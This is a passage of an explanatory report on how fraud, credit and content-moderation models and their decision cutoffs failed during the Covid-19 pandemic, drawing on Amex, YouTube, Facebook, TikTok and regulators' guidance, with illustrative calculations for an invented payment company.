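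During the lockdowns, people shopped at unfamiliar supermarkets, bought groceries and medicine online, and spent large sums at once. These purchases triggered new fraud alerts. Amex staff overrode the model for some kinds of payment it was likely to misjudge, while engineers rebuilt the new version. Testing one idea could take a month because everyone was competing for cloud computing capacity. Amex released the new model to 10% of cardholders in November 2020 and to all 112 million cards in January 2021. The process should have taken about three months but took nearly a year.

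Customer service staff reported no serious problems after the release. Amex described how it responded but gave no false-alarm rate for any stage, so readers can't tell from its account how badly the old model performed.

The best first-hand measurements come from a French bank's online card payments. In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) trained a standard fraud model on 2018 payments, then tested it on other 2018 payments and on payments from 2020 and 2021. AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.66 in one country and from 0.94 to 0.76 in another. The model had become worse at ranking payments, which a new cutoff could not have fixed.

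The pandemic was only one cause. Fraudsters also had two years to change their tactics, and the bank's data for the two periods came from separate datasets. A company that updates its model every year, as Amex does, would probably lose less. Methods that learn only what legitimate payments look like were sometimes more stable, but much less accurate to begin with. One of them, ECOD, had an AUC of 0.62 in both periods in the first country.

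Thimonier and colleagues did not measure how many honest customers the bank would have refused at a fixed cutoff. Companies that sell fraud services made claims about this with little evidence. Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond*, a 2020 paper from its consulting arm, says that false positives "inevitably" spike when almost all spending is unusual, but gives no measurement. According to American Banker's *New fraud controls increased false declines online*, the consultancy CMSPI estimated that about 20% of rejected online payments were false positives.

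Vendors' fraud figures also seem to conflict. Feedzai (2020) reported a 60% rise in fraud rates, while FICO found that card fraud fell in five of 18 countries. Feedzai described attempted fraud and FICO described losses, so both could be right. Neither figure measures how often banks declined honest customers.

The invented payment company could distinguish a change in its honest customers from a rise in fraud. Suppose that in one week it blocks 0.3% of legitimate payments, up from 0.1%, and reviews 6%, up from 2.9%. The table compares that week with one in which fraud triples.

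| | Ordinary week | Honest customers change | Fraud triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 6,990 | 8,970 | 18,970 |
| Payments reviewed | 30,710 | 61,400 | 34,130 |
| Share of blocks that are fraud | 86% | 67% | 95% |

When honest customers change their habits, the review queue doubles but blocks rise by only 28%. The earlier base-rate calculation puts the fraud rate at 1.3% using the blocked band and 19% using the review band, so a rise in fraud alone can't explain both increases. An audit of 100 blocks would confirm this within days.

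Disputes were a less reliable sign of fraud than usual in 2020. Visa warned that people short of money might dispute purchases they had made, and that others might not recognize a merchant's name after buying online for the first time. It cited a report that US cardholders were disputing two to three times as many payments as before. If a company treats every dispute as fraud, it will retrain its model on data that labels some legitimate purchases as fraud.

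Tax and colleagues point out that changes in genuine customers' behavior are mostly not adversarial, because these customers aren't reacting to the fraud system. A correction for their new habits should therefore work as long as the habits last, but fraudsters can exploit it. For example, if a company stops blocking large first-time grocery orders, fraudsters can place them too.

### Credit scores during payment relief

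In the United States, the CARES Act of March 2020 let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to a year. The government also paused payments on the student loans it held. Lenders generally had to report these accounts as "current" if the borrower had been up to date when the pause began. Federal Reserve staff concluded in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) that recent payment history had probably become a less reliable sign of risk.

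Credit scores rose during a severe downturn, most of all for people with poor credit. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession*, tracked a sample of Americans aged 20 to 65. The 10th percentile score rose from 535 to 561 between early 2020 and spring 2021, whereas it fell from 526 to 518 in the previous recession. Of the people who scored below 620 in early 2020, 23% had moved up to the 620–719 category a year later, compared with 15% of those who started below 620 in late 2007.

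Researchers disagree about how much of this increase came from payment relief. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who paused their mortgages and seven for those who didn't (Insurance Journal, *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid*, 2021). The Gazette reported that about 13% of mortgage borrowers had paused payments for at least a month. An extra seven points for 13% of borrowers raises the overall average by less than one point.

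That arithmetic supports the argument by Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, that the main cause was lower credit card utilization, the share of their card limits that people were using. Goodman and colleagues give more weight to relief, and they include student loans, which the mortgage comparison leaves out. Either way, lenders had reason to treat the improvement as possibly temporary, since people used less of their card limits partly because shops were closed and the government had sent them money.

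*The Role of Credit Scores*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tracked people whose credit scores had recently risen above 600. Before the pandemic, their credit card delinquency rate moved much like the national rate. Afterward, the gap between the two rates grew wider than in the past and stayed wide. The essay calls this suggestive evidence that people whose scores rose during the pandemic were financially weaker than people with similar gains in earlier years.

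The error in a fixed cutoff also changed direction. FICO designs its scores to rank borrowers, not to give a fixed probability of repayment. A FICO vice president quoted by Financial Advisor said that stimulus payments and relief programs at first improved the odds of repayment across all scores. As the programs ended, the odds at a given score fell again. A lender that kept the same cutoff throughout would have been too strict at first, then steadily more lenient.

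Lenders were cautious early on. Goodman and colleagues found that applicants with low scores became much less likely to get new credit in 2020. But Zhang and Ding found that by early 2023, people who had moved up to a score of at least 720 had gained an average of $8,193 in card limits, compared with $5,269 for those who stayed between 620 and 719. They don't claim that the higher scores caused the difference, since some of the people who moved up may really have become safer borrowers.

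In the UK, the three main credit agencies agreed to protect people's scores during payment holidays, according to MoneyAge's *Credit agencies to protect scores during payment holidays*. By January 2021, 19% of customers whose payment holidays had ended at the six largest mortgage firms needed further help, compared with 9% at smaller deposit-taking lenders, according to *Coronavirus linked forbearance* by the FCA, the regulator. If credit records show every payment holiday the same way, lenders can't use them to identify the customers who needed further help.

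The UK regulator told MoneySavingExpert (2020) that lenders could still use other sources, such as bank account information, to take account of changes in income, spending and debt. This helped lenders judge risk, but it also meant that a borrower with a protected score could get a different decision.

### What the Bank of England's survey can show

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports on a Bank of England survey from August 2020, in which about 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their models. The survey received 32 responses, but the Bank left six from insurers out of the results, so the figure represents about nine of 26 banks. Those 26 held about 88% of UK bank assets.

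The survey was voluntary, and banks described the effects only as small or large, so it can't show how many more errors the models made or whether they approved or refused too many people. One question covered all of a bank's existing machine learning and data science applications, so the results don't separate fraud models from credit models. Bholat and colleagues suggest that unemployment and mortgage relief were likely causes, but the survey did not test this.

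The other 65% of banks did not necessarily have sound models. A bank that wasn't measuring performance had no errors to report, and banks may have been less frank because the questions came from the regulator's supervisors. In August 2020, many struggling borrowers were also still on payment holidays, so banks could not yet know which loans would go bad.

### YouTube's deliberate move of the cutoff

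YouTube normally uses models to find suspicious videos and people to judge many of them. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that the models flagged. When YouTube lost much of its review capacity, it could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check or let the models remove more videos on their own. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes this as a choice between enforcing its policies too little and enforcing them too much, and says the company chose the latter.

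The payment company would face the same choice if all its reviewers were absent. It would have to replace its two cutoffs with one, approving every payment below it and blocking every payment above it. The table shows what would happen to the 30,710 payments the company usually reviews, 2,000 of which are fraud.

| Single cutoff | Extra frauds approved | Extra honest payments blocked | Share of all blocks that are fraud |
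|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.40 | 1,620 | 330 | 83% |
| 0.10 | 1,080 | 2,790 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 28,710 | 21% |

The scores are equally accurate in every row, so precision falls only because the company decides to block payments it used to review. YouTube made a similar decision and applied it most aggressively to violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy.

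The next table combines YouTube's percentages with counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
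| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) gives 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, which would mean removals slightly less than doubled.

People appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, so more frequent appeals don't explain the rise in reinstatements. Removals rose by 5.8 million and reinstatements by about 120,000, or 2% of the additional removals. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, because most owners never appeal. Many had little reason to, since 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*.

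Some of the new mistakes may have come from decay, because people were posting about a new disease and YouTube had fewer reviewers' verdicts for training its models. The published figures don't show how many mistakes came from these causes and how many from the moved cutoff. But in March, before the increase, YouTube had warned that automated removals would take down some videos that broke no rules. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* argues that platforms choose between kinds of error every day, and that the pandemic only made these choices more visible.

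### Facebook's missing reviewers and appeals

Facebook (2020) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had about 35,000 people working on safety and security, about half of whom reviewed content. It sent the reviewers home in March. By mid-May, most of them could work from home, and Facebook was prioritizing posts about suicide, child safety and terrorism, along with harmful claims about Covid-19.

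The loss of reviewers had opposite effects on different kinds of content. On Facebook, actions against suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second, Gizmodo reported. On Instagram, such actions rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). The second-quarter figures were probably low because the company missed more of this content, which it relied heavily on people to find and judge.

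Hate speech removals on Facebook rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million over the same two quarters. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributes the increase to better automation in several languages. Without a measure of wrongful removals, outsiders can't tell how many of the additional removals were correct.

Appeals would normally have given some indication of how many removals were mistaken, but Facebook could not always offer them. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. Instagram had removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content in the first quarter and restored 690 of them. In the second, it removed more than 380,000 and restored 70. If an analyst used the share of posts restored as the error rate, that rate would appear to have fallen by a factor of almost nine.

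Facebook also stopped measuring the prevalence of violent content and adult nudity for the quarter. Rosen explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* that the company had put removing harmful content ahead of measurement. Facebook therefore lost its usual evidence about both wrongful removals and missed violations in these two categories while it was relying more on automation.

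Facebook still had some evidence of its mistakes. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, and Facebook reviewed many of these complaints. In the second quarter, it restored 533,000 posts that it had removed from its main site as terrorist content, none of them after a formal appeal. But these corrections were not a random sample of its removals.

### An emergency procedure

An operator should begin by identifying which part of the system has failed, because a repair for one failure can make another worse.

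| What failed | Likely signs | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers changed their behavior | Reviews rise much faster than blocks, and audits find more wrongful blocks | Ask customers to confirm the affected kinds of payment, or send these to review |
| Records no longer reflect risk | Scores rise for people on relief although their incomes have fallen | Check other evidence, such as bank account data |
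| Reviewers can't work | Cases wait longer, but scores still match outcomes | Choose a temporary cutoff for each kind of case |

The operator should next limit automatic actions that are hard to undo. YouTube still removed videos without review, but it did not add a strike, a formal penalty, unless it had very high confidence that the video broke the rules. In effect, it used a lower cutoff for removal than for punishment. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Twitter promised not to suspend any account permanently based on automation alone. A payment company can text a customer to confirm a purchase instead of declining it. The reply also gives the company a label for that purchase within minutes, and Amex added features to its model to analyze such replies faster.

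Reversible actions can still do lasting harm. If YouTube restores a video about a local outbreak three weeks late, few people will still need it. So operators should also set a maximum waiting time for appeals and keep enough reviewers to meet it.

Some reviewers should continue to audit random decisions, however long the queue gets. Suppose the payment company can review only 3,000 cases a week, a tenth of its usual number. Auditing 100 random blocks, enough to detect a large fall in precision, would take about 3% of that capacity. But the company couldn't audit enough approved payments, so it would have to watch early disputes and customers' replies for signs of missed fraud.

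A fraud team should also use data from a shorter period. Four weeks after a shock, only about 8% of the past year's data comes from the new conditions, compared with half of the data in an eight-week window. A shorter window contains fewer labels, so the team should recalibrate before it tries to retrain. Visa advised banks to move from monthly or quarterly reports to weekly or daily ones, and to leave travel out of comparisons because almost nobody was traveling.

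Credit models need the opposite treatment because the newest records were misleading. A model trained only on the relief months would rate people who stop paying as safe. Lenders should mark those months in their data and rely more on earlier payment history and current income. The marks remain useful for years. In one set of US mortgages, codes for payment relief and similar arrangements appear in 7.2% of the records used to score loans made in early 2020, but in only about 0.5% for loans made in 2021, according to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026).

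The operator should plan the return to normal on the day it makes the emergency changes. Each manual override needs an owner and an expiry date, after which someone has to justify keeping it. Some customers will keep their new habits after the crisis ends, so the old settings may no longer fit. The operator should test those settings on recent cases and restore them in stages.

Platforms may also decide to keep part of an emergency change. YouTube was bringing reviewers back by September 2020, but Facebook had said in May that it planned to remove more posts automatically. A platform that wants to keep such a change should first measure the error rate of its automatic removals with reviewers and appeals back in place, because no one can tell from the emergency figures whether the removals were accurate.

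## What banks and platforms do, and what regulators ask

An ordinary cutoff needs an owner and a review date, like an emergency one, but companies publish little about either. Stripe publishes its default cutoffs, and Meta's engineers have described a review queue whose settings change every five minutes, but public accounts like these rarely include who may change a cutoff, who checks the change or what the company records. Companies hide the values of their cutoffs to hinder fraudsters, but that is a weak reason to hide how often someone reviews them.

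Outsiders therefore learn more about banks from what regulators expect than from what banks say they do. Large platforms in the European Union have to publish error rates, but the rates are often hard to interpret.

### The US guidance for banks

On April 17, 2026, three US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing models that they had applied to banks for about 15 years, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which includes most fraud and credit scores.

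A cutoff is harder to classify. The guidance excludes rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, and "block every payment that scores over 0.80" could count as one. But the guidance also treats harm from decisions based on a model's output as model risk, and it warns that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it. A bank that tests its fraud model but never its cutoffs would miss part of that risk.

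Under the guidance's section on outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own limits, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Monitoring checks whether the model still works after changes in products, customers, data or markets. That list doesn't include people who adapt to the model, so a fraud team has to add them. The guidance sets no error limits or review dates, but it calls for closer scrutiny of models that affect more business or serve more important purposes.

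A bank that buys its scores has the same responsibilities, even if the vendor won't reveal the code or training data. The bank should monitor the vendor's model and compare the model's scores with outcomes. The control sets and random audits described earlier would let it do both.

The guidance also recommends clear roles, an inventory of models, adequate documentation and "effective challenge," meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. For a fraud cutoff, the manager accountable for losses could be responsible for the cutoff, while someone outside that manager's team tests it. A bank that urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

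The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. They excluded generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank replaced its human reviewers with a language model, the guidance would still cover the fraud score but not the language model, so the bank would have to choose suitable controls for it.

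SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC, which regulates national banks, published its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The regulators plan to ask banks how they use AI, including the kinds the guidance does not cover.

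The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority is more specific about responsibility. Its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, is aimed at banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The regulator asks these banks to put a senior manager in charge of their model risk framework. It also asks them to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if those rules aren't models. That may include a bank's whole set of fraud rules, though a single cutoff isn't complex enough.

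The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its rules for high-risk systems cover record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's credit cutoff and fraud cutoff can fall under different rules.

### Published error rates for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, most platforms must report once a year, but those with at least 45 million EU users must report every six months and pay for a yearly independent audit. The first reports in a standard, machine-readable format came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025.

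TikTok's figures show how hard it is to compare one period with the next. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when the company removed 27.8 million items. In the second half it removed about 112 million. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate.

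TikTok's implied error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. But TikTok counted comments for the first time in the second period, so the increase doesn't show that its cutoffs had decayed. At 2.4%, about 2.5 million automatic decisions in six months would have been wrong.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the new reports from eight platforms. The first three columns of figures below come from their study. The last is the share of cases that broke the rules, which follows from the other three if they all describe the same cases:

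share of bad cases = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

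YouTube's high accuracy is weak evidence that its automation works, because a system that flagged nothing would also have been right 98.9% of the time. YouTube's recall implies that automation caught about one violation in 670. TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the cases were violations, so they can't describe a random sample of posts.

TikTok's recall is also identical to the share of violating content that its automated systems acted on. If TikTok calculated recall that way, the figure leaves out every violation that nobody caught. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from one set of decisions, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 89% or higher, which is above what Snapchat reported. Averaging across countries might explain this, since Snapchat reported its results by country. A ranking of these platforms by any one column would mostly reflect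 differences in how they calculated their figures.

### What a half-yearly average hides

Even a correctly calculated average can hide weeks of failure. Suppose the invented payment company has 22 ordinary weeks, in which 85.8% of its blocks are fraud, and four weeks when fraud is rare, in which only 64.4% are. Its precision for the half-year is 84.4%. That is only 1.4 points below the figure for ordinary weeks, partly because the company blocks fewer payments when fraud is rare, so those weeks count for less in the average.

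TikTok reinstated 4.4% of removed videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 (8.95 million of 204.5 million), according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, and 4.8% in the fourth quarter (8.36 million of 175.3 million), according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Over the same two quarters, the automated share of removals fell from 91% to 87%. A half-yearly report would give only one figure for each measure, so it would not show these quarterly changes.

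An average can also hide a failure in one kind of content. TikTok's overall accuracy rose slightly in the first half of 2025, but Social Media Today noted that automated detection of sexual content in advertisements declined. The reports also arrive late, so if a cutoff failed in the first week of July, the public would not see its effect on the average until the end of February.

The EU rules require error rates for each official language, which could expose some failures confined to particular languages. But Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown of either kind. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered only seven.

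### Checking the reports against the database

Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision for a public database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says that matching categories now make it possible to check platforms' transparency reports against these records. Trujillo and colleagues did this with 630 million records from the second half of 2025.

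The two sources often disagreed. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X made practically all of its decisions on the day the content appeared but marked almost all of them as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible.

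The researchers scored each platform's data from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). X got 4.67 for its report and 1.00 for its database records, which suggests that separate teams prepare them. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgment, and they rate the reporting, not the moderation. But if a platform doesn't mark which decisions were automatic, an outsider can't use the database to tell when those decisions got worse. Late records are also a problem, and half of X's took more than 30 days to arrive.

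The most widely quoted figure comes from appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed. The 30% is not an error rate for all decisions, because appealed decisions are not a random sample.

The same problem affects the figure for independent dispute bodies, which overruled Facebook, Instagram or TikTok in 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025. Those bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes. Meta's appeal figures may be even less reliable, because the Commission has preliminarily found that the company's process for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

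### Meta's plan for AI-led enforcement

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, such models had taken over about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year (*Financial Times*, cited in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

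If a language model decides the uncertain cases that people used to review, those decisions become automatic too, and the company loses the labels its reviewers produced.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for AI enforcement. Meta compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently beats current methods. Every model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks," and Meta then monitors it for unexpected changes. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

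Meta does not publish the benchmarks, the cutoffs, the size of its test samples or a schedule for reviewing them. It also reports its results as relative changes. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught twice as much violating content as review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Without the original mistake rate, readers can't work out how many posts the new system would wrongly remove.

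Meta later claimed that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. The models could still do much worse than people on some kinds of cases. For example, if mistakes doubled in languages that account for a tenth of all mistakes but fell by 26% elsewhere, the total would still fall by 13%.

Meta has also changed the underlying model. It had been using Google's Gemini but told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Any cutoff Meta chose for Gemini's output would need retesting on Muse Spark's. The Decoder also reports that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions. As reviewers leave, Meta will have fewer new decisions for training and comparison.

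### Critics and Meta's reply

Some Meta employees say the change is going too fast. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that some teams have only half to two-thirds of their former staff. Meta replied by citing the 13% and 10% figures and said that users can appeal. But *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose accounts by mistake can often appeal only to AI, which seems to conflict with Meta's promise that people decide these appeals.

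After an error, outsiders need to know which system acted and which limit was crossed. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. A record of the system and the limit could have shown on the first day why the account was suspended.

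In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts more than his opponent's. Meta blamed technical errors, but prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates. Wallace reports that Meta's measures included having a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Such quick review limits the harm from a bad cutoff without changing the cutoff, though Meta could hardly offer it to every user.

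These cases are too few and too prominent to show whether Meta's overall error rate has risen, but they give some reason not to rely on Meta's averages alone. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, has asked for stronger evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, called for regular audits of actual performance and publication of Meta's test results.

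The Oversight Board now has confidential early access to the new system. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public how platforms should test such systems and when they should pass cases to people. The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

Outside review has changed automatic decisions. After Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, the Oversight Board advised Meta to improve how it recognized such posts. In 30 days in early 2023, the improvements contributed to 2,500 posts being sent to human review instead of being removed, according to the Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

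### Questions for an outside examiner

Examiners, such as bank supervisors, platforms' auditors or merchants checking a vendor, can see cutoff values in confidence. A company's need for secrecy is therefore no reason to withhold the values from them.

| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why is the cutoff at this value? | The assumed cost of each kind of error, the limit on reviewers' time, and the data used to choose the value |
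| Who can change it, and who checks the change? | A named owner, an independent reviewer, and a dated log of changes with reasons |
| What does a score at the cutoff mean now? | A recent reliability table with narrow bins on both sides of the cutoff |
| How often is each automatic band wrong? | Random audits of blocks and approvals, with sample sizes and results by country, language or product |
| How old is the evidence? | The dates of each decision and its label |
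| What would make the company act? | Written alarm limits, past alarms and what staff did about them |
| Has the model changed since someone set the cutoff? | Control-set results and the model version stored with each decision |
| Are people probing the cutoff? | Weekly counts and audited samples from just inside the approved band |
| What happens to people wrongly blocked? | Reasons given, waiting times for appeals, and reversals by type of decision |
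| Can the company undo a bad change? | Saved earlier settings and the date someone last tested a rollback |

If the company answers the fourth question with a single accuracy figure, the examiner should ask how accurate it would be to do nothing.

The examiner should also test the records, for example by picking 20 automatic decisions at random from the past year and asking the company to reproduce each one, with its score, model version and cutoff. If the company reproduces all 20, the examiner can be about 95% confident that it could reproduce at least 86% of that year's automatic decisions.

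A company that has never audited its approved band can start next week, but it can't recover scores and settings it never saved. The examiner should therefore ask it to start saving scores and settings immediately, even before they agree on how many cases to audit.
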